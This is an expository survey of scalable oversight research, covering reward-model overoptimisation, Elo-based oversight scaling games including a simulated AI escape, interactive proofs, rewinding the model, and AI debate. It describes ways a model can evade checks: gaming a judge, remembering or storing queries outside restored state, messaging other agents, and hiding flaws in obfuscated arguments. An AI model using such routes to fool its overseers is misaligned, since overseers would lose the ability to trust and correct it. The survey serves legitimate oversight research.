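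But a discriminator that trains only on the student's latest responses can lose the ability to recognise older mistakes, and the student may start making them again. Ma and colleagues therefore filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. In tests on students with seven and eight billion parameters, this raised average win rates by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training on fresh responses alone. The discriminator was also steadier, with its accuracy on the newest responses falling below chance once instead of six times. However, the older examples make the score lag behind the student. For example, if the student already matches the teacher but the stored responses are half A and half B, the score still favours A by 0.77 until newer responses replace the old ones.

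Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of replacing a reward model during training. Suppose a new one takes over after each of k equal stretches, and α and β stay the same. The true score then changes by

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Its peak is k times as high and k times as far from the original policy as with a single reward model. Gao and colleagues expect this to fail when k is large. In their account, replacing the reward model also does not reduce the ordinary selection error from the first example, which is part of α. Each new reward model is trained on the same labeller's judgments, so it learns that labeller's mistakes.

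Updating the judge during training therefore corrects errors that come from falling behind the policy, but it doesn't give the judge any test outside its class F. A model can also do better on the judge's tests without doing better work, as with the discriminator that taught a model to edit like a human programmer without fixing more bugs.

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) proposes stating the limits of such a result. A student is indistinguishable from its teacher only relative to a set of prompts, a class of discriminators, a number of queries q and an amount of computation t. No discriminator within these limits can tell which model it is dealing with more than ½ + ε of the time. For discriminators that judge one response at a time, this is the F-distance with the size of F stated, since the excess over ½ is half the difference between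 the two models' average scores.

In Hasan's main test, a Llama model received a teacher's and a student's response to the same prompt and had to identify the teacher's. It was right about 66% of the time before distillation and 58% afterwards, which is an advantage over guessing of 0.158 and 0.081. A standard measure of similarity in meaning rose from 0.788 to 0.862, but this doesn't show how easily a judge could still tell the two apart.

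Such figures give only a lower limit on what the whole class can detect, because an untested discriminator might do better. But they are more trustworthy than a training score in one respect, because Hasan's students did not train against these discriminators. If they had, some of the drop in advantage might have come from changes that only those discriminators could not detect.

### Scaling laws for oversight

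Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable model that tries to defeat it. They use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is E₁ and its opponent's is E₂, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Each side's rating in the game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises linearly with its general ability, and flattens again once more ability no longer helps.

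The researchers measured these lines for language models in four games. In *Mafia*, a group tries to identify a hidden opponent. In *Backdoor Code*, the overseer looks for planted flaws. *Wargames* simulates an AI's attempt to escape from a company, and in *Debate* a judge decides between two models. Greater general ability helped the overseer in *Debate* and *Wargames* but hardly helped its opponent, so the overseer's own ability mattered more than the gap between them. In *Backdoor Code*, general ability helped the opponent more than the overseer.

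The same study also covers *nested* oversight, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps helps only if the game already favours the overseer, and even then more steps are not always better. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's skill in the game, and the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. With no other advantage, the overseer wins 9.1% of the time in a single step. With two steps of 200 points each, the chance that both succeed is 5.8%. If the rules give the overseer a head start of 400 points, the chance of success is 50% with one step, 57.7% with two and 55.7% with three.

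Using the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues calculated the success rate of nested oversight for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| *Debate* | 51.7% |
| *Mafia* | 13.5% |
| *Backdoor Code* | 10.0% |
| *Wargames* | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger models. All these rates are projections, because the researchers measured single games and did not run the chains of overseers. The opponents also did not train against the overseers, so the rates leave out the effect of optimisation that the reward-model experiments measured. The differences between games are probably more informative than the exact rates, since they suggest that task design can matter as much as the gap in ability.

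### Undetected errors in automated research

AI companies hope to use AI agents for research on alignment itself, which people would then have to judge. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Much of the research consists of judgements that people often get wrong, such as what an experiment on a small model implies about a more powerful one. Agents trained on human approval will make fewer of the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will be concentrated where reviewers are weakest.

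Even without training, review leaves a higher proportion of subtle errors. If a body of work contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, then 90 of the 100 remaining errors are subtle. Training on the reviewers' verdicts also changes which errors appear in the next piece of work. Human researchers seek approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training optimises for it much more strongly, and that AI errors may be harder to spot because they don't resemble human ones.

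Combining many studies may not help. If five studies each have a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that all five are flawed is one in 100,000 if the flaws are independent, but one in ten if the flaw would come from an assumption they all share. Agents that share weights and training data may well make the same mistakes, so anyone who treats their results as independent would be far too confident.

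This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it concerns the kind of errors that remain. More capable agents may still make fewer errors overall, as in *SpecBench*. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the remaining errors. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

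## How a limited overseer can check one stronger model

The judges in those experiments read a finished response and scored it. An overseer can also question the model, choose its questions at random and demand evidence. Each of these adds tests to the overseer's class F, so the overseer may be able to check work it could not do itself.

Choosing the divisor at random makes casting out nines harder to evade. The standard check accepts 498 as the answer to 17 × 24 because it differs from the correct answer, 408, by 90, a multiple of nine. If the model can predict that the overseer will always divide by nine, it can make all its errors multiples of nine. If the overseer instead waits for the answer and then divides by a random prime below 1,000, a wrong answer passes only if that prime divides the error. There are 168 such primes, and at most seven of them can divide an error smaller than a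 million, so such an error passes at most about 4% of the time.

### Checking a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a similar check for matrices in 1977. A model claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The standard way to compute the product takes about n³ multiplications. The overseer instead picks a vector t with n entries, each chosen at random from 0 and 1, and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes about 3n² multiplications.

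If C is right, the two results always match. If C is wrong, they match at most half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the short proof:

1. The difference D = AB − C has at least one entry that is not zero, say in row j and column k.
2. Fix every entry of t except the k-th. Entry j of Dt is then a fixed number plus D_jk times the k-th entry of t.
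3. That sum has different values when the k-th entry is 0 and when it is 1, so it is zero for at most one of them. For the other, the results don't match.

If each trial uses a fresh vector, a wrong matrix passes all 20 trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. For n = 10,000, computing the product takes a trillion multiplications, and the 20 trials take about six billion.

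The 20 trials together form a single test, which averages 1 on correct products and almost 0 on wrong ones. If the reference behaviour is always correct, a policy within ε of it on this test is wrong at most about ε of the time. So the overseer can enforce correct products even if it lacks the compute to calculate them itself. This is consistent with the regularity lemma, because the lemma's imitator grows with the number of possible answers, and there are exponentially many possible matrices. The overseer must choose t after it receives C, since a model that knew t in advance could pick a wrong C that passes.

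Evidence can do the same for yes-or-no answers. In the earlier example, an imitator that used only a number's last digit could pass for an expert on primes. If the overseer demands a factor whenever the model answers "not prime", it can check the claim with one division. Short proofs also exist that a number is prime, so an imitator that had to supply a proof for either answer could no longer pass by guessing.

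### Correct answers from a faulty program

A failed check shows that an answer is wrong but doesn't give the right one. *Self-correction*, which Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld described in 1993, can give the right answer for some functions.

The simplest case is a *linear* function of n bits, which returns 1 if an odd number of certain chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. These are the parity functions mentioned earlier. Suppose a program computes such a function f but is wrong on 5% of inputs, and nobody knows which ones. To find f(x), the overseer takes three steps:

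1. It picks a random string r and flips every bit of x where r has a 1. Call the result x + r.
2. It asks the program for its answers on r and on x + r.
3. It adds the two answers, counting 1 + 1 as 0.

If both answers are right, subtracting f(r) from f(x + r) gives f(x), because f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). The strings r and x + r are each completely random on their own, so the program is wrong on each 5% of the time, and on at least one of them at most 10% of the time. The overseer repeats this 15 times with fresh random strings and takes the majority answer. That answer is wrong only if at least eight of the 15 results are wrong, which happens at most about 3 times in 100,000.

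A version for multiplication lets an overseer that can only add find 17 × 24 using a program that always answers 418 to that question. Suppose the program gives the last three digits of a product and is wrong on 5% of all pairs of three-digit inputs. The overseer randomly splits 17 into 612 + 405 and 24 into 350 + 674, sums whose last three digits are 017 and 024. It then has the program multiply each part of 17 by each part of 24. If the program gets all four products right, it returns 200, 488, 750 and 970, which add up to 2,408, so the answer is 408. Each pair is random on its own, so the program has a 5% chance of getting it wrong, and the sum of the four products is wrong at most 20% of the time. If the overseer repeats this 15 times with new random splits and takes the majority answer, it is wrong at most about 0.4% of the time.

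The overseer can get the correct answer on any input from either of two programs that fail on different inputs, even if it can't tell where either one fails. This seems to contradict the principle that an overseer can guarantee only what its tests can tell apart. The principle still holds for the program itself, since nothing here ensures that the program is right about 17 × 24. But the overseer relies on its own way of combining the program's other answers instead of using its answer to that question.

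Self-correction relies on algebraic structure, which ties the value at any input to values at random inputs, and on a bound on the program's average error, which ordinary sampling can provide. If the overseer compares the program's answers on 59 random inputs with trusted ones and finds no mistake, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. Self-correction then turns this guarantee about the average into one about each input, so a small block of errors that would take trillions of queries to find does no harm.

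The program can even help to test itself, because the overseer can check on random inputs whether the answers to x and y add up to the answer to x + y. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains that a program which passes such a self-test can be corrected with as much confidence as the overseer wants. (This particular check shows only that the program is close to some linear function, so the overseer also has to make sure it is the right one.)

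Most requests to language models have no such structure. An essay on one topic can't be recovered by combining essays on random topics. The 10% bound also assumes that the program answers each question separately. A model that remembers r could recognise x + r and adjust its second answer.

### Interactive proofs

An *interactive proof* is a conversation in which a powerful *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* with limited computing time that a claim is true. In oversight, the model is the prover and the overseer is the verifier. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the two standard requirements:

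- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover always convinces the verifier.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover convinces the verifier with probability above some small δ, whatever strategy it uses.

Soundness is enforcement with a small error rate, since it covers every strategy, however contrived.

The *sum-check protocol* lets a verifier check a claim about the sum of a polynomial g over all ways of setting its n variables to 0 or 1. The sum has 2ⁿ terms, but the verifier needs only n rounds. For example, working modulo 101, let g(x, y) = x + y − xy, which is 1 if x or y is 1, and 0 if both are 0. The four values add up to 3, but suppose the model outputs 4.

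1. The overseer asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a function of x. The right function is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The model needs a total of 4, so it has to send something else, such as 2x + 1.
2. The overseer picks a random x, say 5. The model's function gives 11 and the right one gives 6. The model now has to defend the false claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 11.
3. The overseer asks for g(5, y) as a function of y. The right function is 5 − 4y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so the model has to send something else again, such as y + 5.
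4. The overseer picks a random y, say 7, and works out g(5, 7) = −23 itself, which is 78 modulo 101. The model's function gives 12, so the overseer rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the model escapes detection only if the overseer happens to pick that point in one of the two rounds. The probability of this is at most 2/101, and a larger modulus can make it as small as the overseer likes. With n variables and polynomials of degree d in each variable, the probability is at most nd divided by the modulus.

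Adi Shamir's theorem, published in 1992, extends the method to every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. This question has the form "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a move …", and arithmetic can express it. If p is 1 for true and 0 for false, "for every x" becomes p(0) · p(1), and "there is an x" becomes 1 − (1 − p(0))(1 − p(1)). Each of these steps can double the degree of the polynomial, so the protocol adds rounds that reduce it, using the fact that x² = x when x is 0 or 1.

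The verifier reduces a claim it can't check to another claim, and repeats this until it reaches one it can check. The medical board did something similar when it used a predictor's answers about small cliques to check its answers about larger ones. In general, the prover may need exponential time. *Doubly-efficient* proofs are for computations that are feasible to run. The honest prover then takes polynomial time, and the verifier takes far less time than it would need to run the computation.

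### When the task depends on human judgement

In the last step of the example, the overseer worked out g(5, 7) using a formula for g, which it could do even though 5 and 7 are neither true nor false. We have no such formula for human judgement. A lawyer can say whether a given clause is acceptable, but can't give a verdict on a clause whose bits are 5 and 7.

Researchers model human judgement as an *oracle*, a function that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. A protocol *relativises* if it works for every oracle. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, whom Chen and colleagues quote, considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. The proof that interactive proofs cover PSPACE does not. Debate avoids this problem by adding a second model and assuming that one of the two is truthful.

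With a single model, no efficient protocol can work for every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose the model must decide whether the number of "yes" answers among a million human judgements is odd. If it misreports one judgement, the result is reversed, and an overseer that checks 1,000 judgements at random has only a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

Chen and colleagues' July 2026 paper therefore restricts the problem. It calls a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In their simplest protocol for such computations, the overseer proceeds as follows:

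1. The model runs the computation, records every query and answer, and commits to the record with a cryptographic hash, so that it can't change the record later.
2. The model proves, by a known cryptographic protocol, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
3. The overseer asks to see 2/ε random entries and puts those queries to the oracle itself.

If the output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, so the spot check misses all of them at most about 13.5% of the time. When ε = 1%, the overseer needs 200 human judgements to achieve this rate, or 1,375 to reduce it below one in a million. These numbers are the same whether the computation uses a million judgements or a billion.

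The paper also gives a cryptography-free protocol for robust computations and a protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and factors for the desired confidence. The length of the input is n, the number of oracle queries in the computation is ℓ, and the computation's depth, D, is the longest chain of steps that depend on each other. The number of levels, d, is greater than 1 if some queries depend on the answers to others.

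| Setting | Overseer's oracle queries | Overseer's computing time | Provers it is sound against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust, no cryptography | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | All |
| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Polynomial-time |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | n | Polynomial-time |

The overseer needs only one query to a low-degree oracle, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point. But the overseer has to be able to query the oracle at points like (5, 7), so a person can't serve as the oracle. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but the polynomial's value at such a point generally depends on every entry, so the overseer needs a trusted source for that value.

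Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and an important result should not depend on a few of them. They also suggest that asking several people and taking the majority could make a task robust. This works less well when one bad part makes the whole unacceptable, as in their example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one passage in 1,000 is harmful, the model has to misreport only one judgement to make the contract look acceptable. If several people judge each passage, the model has to misreport about half the judgements on the harmful passage, which is still only one in 2,000 overall. With ε at that level, the protocol needs about 4,000 judgements, while reading the whole contract takes 1,000.

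The honest model also needs access to the oracle. If people can't make all the judgements, the model has to predict them, and the overseer rejects the proof if any checked prediction is wrong. An honest model that mispredicts 1% of judgements would fail a check of 200 predictions about 87% of the time. The overseer could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need a larger sample.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) removes the need for robustness by having the oracle sign its answers cryptographically. The model can then prove that it used genuine answers throughout, so the protocol works for every computation with an oracle. The overseer has to trust whoever signs. If the oracle is a human expert, the expert still has to make and sign every judgement, so the method saves only the overseer's time.

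### Rewinding the model

The hash in the July protocol stops the model from inventing each entry of its record to suit the overseer's questions. An overseer that runs the model on its own computers can do this more simply. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the overseer saves a copy of the model's state when the model fixes its record, asks for one entry, then restores the copy before asking for the next. No answer can depend on the other questions, so the record is as fixed as if the model had written it down. Restoring the state would also stop a model from remembering r and recognising x + r.

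This October 2026 protocol also assumes robustness. The overseer reads the whole computation once in advance and can then check it on any number of inputs. Each check takes about 1/ε oracle queries and about n + m + 1/ε computing time, where m is the length of the output. The honest model's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation. The guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power and doesn't rely on cryptography.

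Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage now that AI is putting cryptographic assumptions under more scrutiny. They cite October 2026 preprints from OpenAI and Anthropic, still under review, whose AI-discovered results would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain search problems are. If those results hold, there is also a faster algorithm for the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on.

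The guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere the overseer doesn't restore. For example, an agent that can write to an outside file or message another agent could keep a record of earlier questions.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a classifier of handwritten digits as the oracle. The classifier received six pixels of an image at a time and named the right digit for 59.4% of such views. The computation determined whether most views of an image supported a given digit, using 256 views in the smallest test and 67 million in the largest. The overseer needed only about 76 queries at every size, and its chance of accepting a wrong result was less than one in a trillion. Compared with running the computation directly at the largest size, the overseer took about an eighth of the time and the prover took about 60 times as long.

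The task was favourable to the protocol. The researchers chose 50 images with robust results, for which typically about 30% of the answers could change without changing the majority. They point out that an overseer could also have estimated this majority without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is useful for computations that do more with the answers than take a majority, but the experiment did not include any.

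### When the overseer makes mistakes

In the robust protocols, human judgement defines the right answer and a computer does the checking. Zhang and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper, have a person check a language model's claim, and they allow for mistakes in the checking. Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does so. A false claim then passes with probability at most

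1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1 and divides it by this number after each passed check. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ and rejects it at the first failed check. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

Zhang and colleagues work through Freivalds' check with two targets. The person should accept a wrong matrix at most δ = 5% of the time, which requires a score of at least 20, and should accept a correct matrix at least 90% of the time. If the person carries out each check correctly about 99% of the time, as they assume, the score is about 15.5 after four checks and 30.7 after five. Five checks meet both targets, since the person still accepts a correct matrix at least 91% of the time. A sixth would bring that figure below 90%, because every check is another chance for a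 mistake. Multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort misses the first target, because they assume the person gets this right only 93.8% of the time. But these reliability figures are assumptions, and if direct multiplication is half as demanding as they suppose, it meets both targets too.

The same method does badly on a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a random check finds the problem only 1% of the time. With c = 0.9, the person would need 332 passed checks, so checking all 100 requirements once would be less work. The method works better on a matrix because half of all possible checks would reveal a single wrong entry. Robustness similarly helps by forcing a model with a wrong result to give many wrong answers.

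Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people. They simulated a looser version in which one language model questioned another, without prescribed checks or a score. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% to 9% of cases. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. Questioning did not help there, probably because Haiku could not evaluate the replies.

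### Knowing what to check

Chen and colleagues point out that their protocols require the overseer to have a description of the computation. The overseer may be far too weak to run the computation, but it has to know which judgements the task requires and how to combine them. They leave open whether similar protocols exist for tasks that people don't know how to do. The rewinding protocol has the same requirement, and the person reviewing a schedule needs a complete list of the schedule's requirements. A developer may be able to supply such a description for a program that has to meet a written specification. But a safety assessment may depend on what an experiment with a small model implies about a much larger one, and nobody has a procedure for settling that question, even with unlimited time and access to experts.

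## Debate between two models before a limited judge

In debate, a second model is rewarded for finding and pointing out the first model's mistakes, which an overseer questioning a single model would have to find itself. The overseer then has to judge only the points on which the two models disagree.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Two models, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The debate is a zero-sum game, and the models train by playing it against each other.

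Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, Alice loses, because Bali was good enough to beat Alaska.

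The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. A novice can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end. One game between strong players is evidence about which opening was better.

Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true as an open empirical question. They tested debate on handwritten digits, with a classifier as the judge and two agents that argued by revealing single pixels. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

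### What debate can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time check H so that they can compare debate with other kinds of oversight. If one model submits an answer with supporting evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?", which make up the class NP. If a second model, Bob, can reply, the question becomes "is there an x such that, for every reply y, H accepts?" Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE when both models play optimally.

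Counting primes shows how a dispute narrows. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says 78,500.

1. Alice has to say how many of these primes lie below 500,000 and how many above. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, but Alice's numbers must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong.
2. Bob says which half is wrong, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.
3. After at most 20 splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether it is prime.

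The judge does a few additions and one primality test. Debate can settle any problem in PSPACE without the algebra that single-model proofs need, so the judge can be a person.

The judge can also decide a debate by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made of s logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and the values of that gate and its two inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or 33 bits for a billion gates. The paper also proves that reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, where n is the length of the input in bits.

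Both PSPACE results allow the debaters unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half contains the error, and for large enough numbers no real model could work that out.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no fix for it.

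For example, let N be the product of two large random primes, and suppose Alice claims that N is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test, Miller–Rabin, to learn that N is not prime, but no known practical method finds the factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which. If the factor is equally likely to be in any range, Bob has a one in ten chance of guessing the right one. Alice then splits the range he chose into ten again, and after 20 rounds the chance that Bob has guessed right every time is one in 10²⁰.

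Bob could tell the judge that the argument must have a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. In this example the judge could also run Miller–Rabin, but most questions people would want to debate have no such quick test.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out the entire argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob names one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any error by going through the steps in order, so an honest debater wins with a polynomial amount of work even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. In the factoring example, Alice would have to list every possible factor separately, and nobody could write such a list for a number with hundreds of digits.

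Every efficient protocol with a single model fails when misreporting one of a million human judgements would reverse the result. Debate handles this case. If the second model, Bob, can predict what people would say, he points to the misreported judgement, and the overseer asks people for only that one.

People often disagree, so another version of the protocol lets Alice state probabilities. In the paper's example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study as flawed. Alice might predict that three-quarters of raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls raters and compares the result with Alice's figure. The number of raters needed doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it does depend on K, which limits how much small shifts in people's answers can change the final result. With the constants in the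 proof, K = 1 requires about 20 million raters. A protocol designed for practical use could presumably use far fewer.

The larger burden falls on Alice. A programmer model would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's own reasoning may be short while a version that people can check is too long for the model to produce. This is why debate narrows disputes step by step, but narrowing brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

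### Arguments that survive small errors

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) still narrow the debate but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice then chooses which subclaim to debate further.

The protocol works for arguments that small errors can't overturn. A breakdown into subclaims is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. This bound must hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

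In the paper's example, a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. If there are 12 studies, eight support the drug, and the conclusion changes only if at least two of those eight are wrong, because six of 12 is not a majority. If each study is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong studies among the eight is at most 8ε. The probability that two or more are wrong is therefore at most half that, or 4ε, so ρ = 4.

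If only 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, a single error would change the conclusion and ρ would be 50. A mathematical proof in which all q steps must be right has ρ = q.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others), which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own, as above.

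### Prover-estimator debate step by step

Let d be the number of times the debate narrows.

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability produces a yes or a no. If it matches Alice's answer, Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
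3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A second random draw, from these probabilities, makes each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out what this implies for the claim. Alice gains if the result lies on the side of Bob's earlier probability that Alice named, and loses if it lies on the other side. The amount is the size of the difference, multiplied by 1/ρ^d.
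5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. The multiplier grows by a factor of ρ each time.
6. After the last narrowing, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice has to supply the evidence for it without access to the rest of the debate, so that Alice can't tailor the evidence to what Bob said. The reward again depends on how far off Bob's probability was and on whether Alice named the right direction, now with a multiplier of 1.

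Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose the debate about the 12 studies narrows once, so that the multipliers are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Eight of the studies support the drug, and Alice says so. The table shows Alice's average reward for each of three things Bob might do.

| Bob's probabilities | From step 1 | From the subclaims | From the human check | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
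| 40% for the drug, correct for the studies | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 40% for the drug, adjusted for the studies | 0.025 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.175 |

In the second row, Bob's probabilities for the studies imply a 100% chance that the drug works. This is 0.6 above the earlier 40%, and a quarter of that gap is 0.15. In the third row, Bob avoids this inconsistency by claiming a 60% chance that two of the eight studies, chosen at random, are wrong, which gives each study a 15% chance of being wrong. Alice picks one study, a person confirms it, and Bob's error of 0.15 counts in full.

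Bob does worst by lying, and lying about the studies too doesn't help him. Stability ensures that he can spread an error at most four times as thinly over the subclaims, and the multiplier grows fourfold to compensate.

### Why the estimator need not find the flaw

Now suppose that Alice is dishonest and claims that N, the product of two large primes, is prime. One of the q = 10 claims that a range contains no factor of N is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives a probability of 0 that N is prime. He also says that exactly one of the range claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each is true with probability 90%.

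Every draw from these probabilities contains one false claim, which agrees with Bob's initial 0, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. Alice then picks a range and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and Bob is off by 0.1. One time in ten it is false and Bob is off by 0.9 in the other direction. Leaving out the multiplier, Alice's average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

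In the original game, Alice would have survived nine rounds out of ten with the same argument. If Alice hides the flaw again by splitting the chosen range into ten smaller ones, Bob gives each a 1% chance of containing the factor. The typical error shrinks from 1/q to 1/q², and Alice still can't gain from it.

Alice could gain from knowing something about the ranges that Bob doesn't. If she had searched one range completely and found no factor, she could pick it every time and collect 0.1. To prevent this, Bob has to search that range too, then give it 100% and the others 8/9 each. He needs to know what Alice knows about the subclaims, but not whether each one is true.

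Prover-estimator debate benefits from a result that limits overseers elsewhere. According to the regularity lemma, an imitator somewhat larger than the tests can pass them without matching the expert, which is a problem for an overseer that relies on those tests. In this debate, the tests are whatever Alice can compute, and the imitator is Bob, whose probabilities only have to satisfy outcome indistinguishability for those tests. Alice can exploit an error in Bob's probabilities only if she can detect it, so her limited ability to distinguish them from the truth limits what she can gain from a dishonest argument.

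The proof constructs Bob much as the lemma constructs its imitator. The construction here starts with equal probabilities for all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims. After a number of corrections proportional to 2^q/δ², no test based on Alice's strategy finds a gap of δ or more.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that nobody can run this procedure, because every correction uses the true answers. The procedure shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training has to find one. Bob's size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but about 69 billion for the 12 studies, so Alice has to break claims into a few parts at a time.

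### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantee for an honest Alice also requires an *𝒜-provable* breakdown, where 𝒜 is the set of strategies open to Alice, such as all networks of a certain size. A breakdown is 𝒜-provable if a single strategy in 𝒜 answers the main question and every subclaim correctly and can supply the evidence for the final check.

- *Completeness*: if the breakdown is ρ-stable and 𝒜-provable for a question, some strategy for Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
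- *Soundness*: for any strategy of Alice's, some Bob limits Alice's average reward to Pr[Alice is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η. Bob's size grows with 1/η².

If η is small enough, a prover that is often wrong earns less than an honest one. The equilibrium theorem follows from this gap. Suppose that both conditions hold on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and that training comes within ε/ρ^(d+1) of a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first. Then Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The 5ε is the sum of 2ε for questions where a condition fails, ε for η, and 2ε for the approximation in the equilibrium.

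For ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers. But with ρ = 4 and five rounds of narrowing, training has to come within 0.01/4,096, or about 2.4 in a million, of equilibrium, and the conditions may fail no more often than that. The gap in rewards also shrinks with every round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, which is 1,024 here. If Bob picked among 12 subclaims at random each time, it would take about 12⁵, or nearly 250,000.

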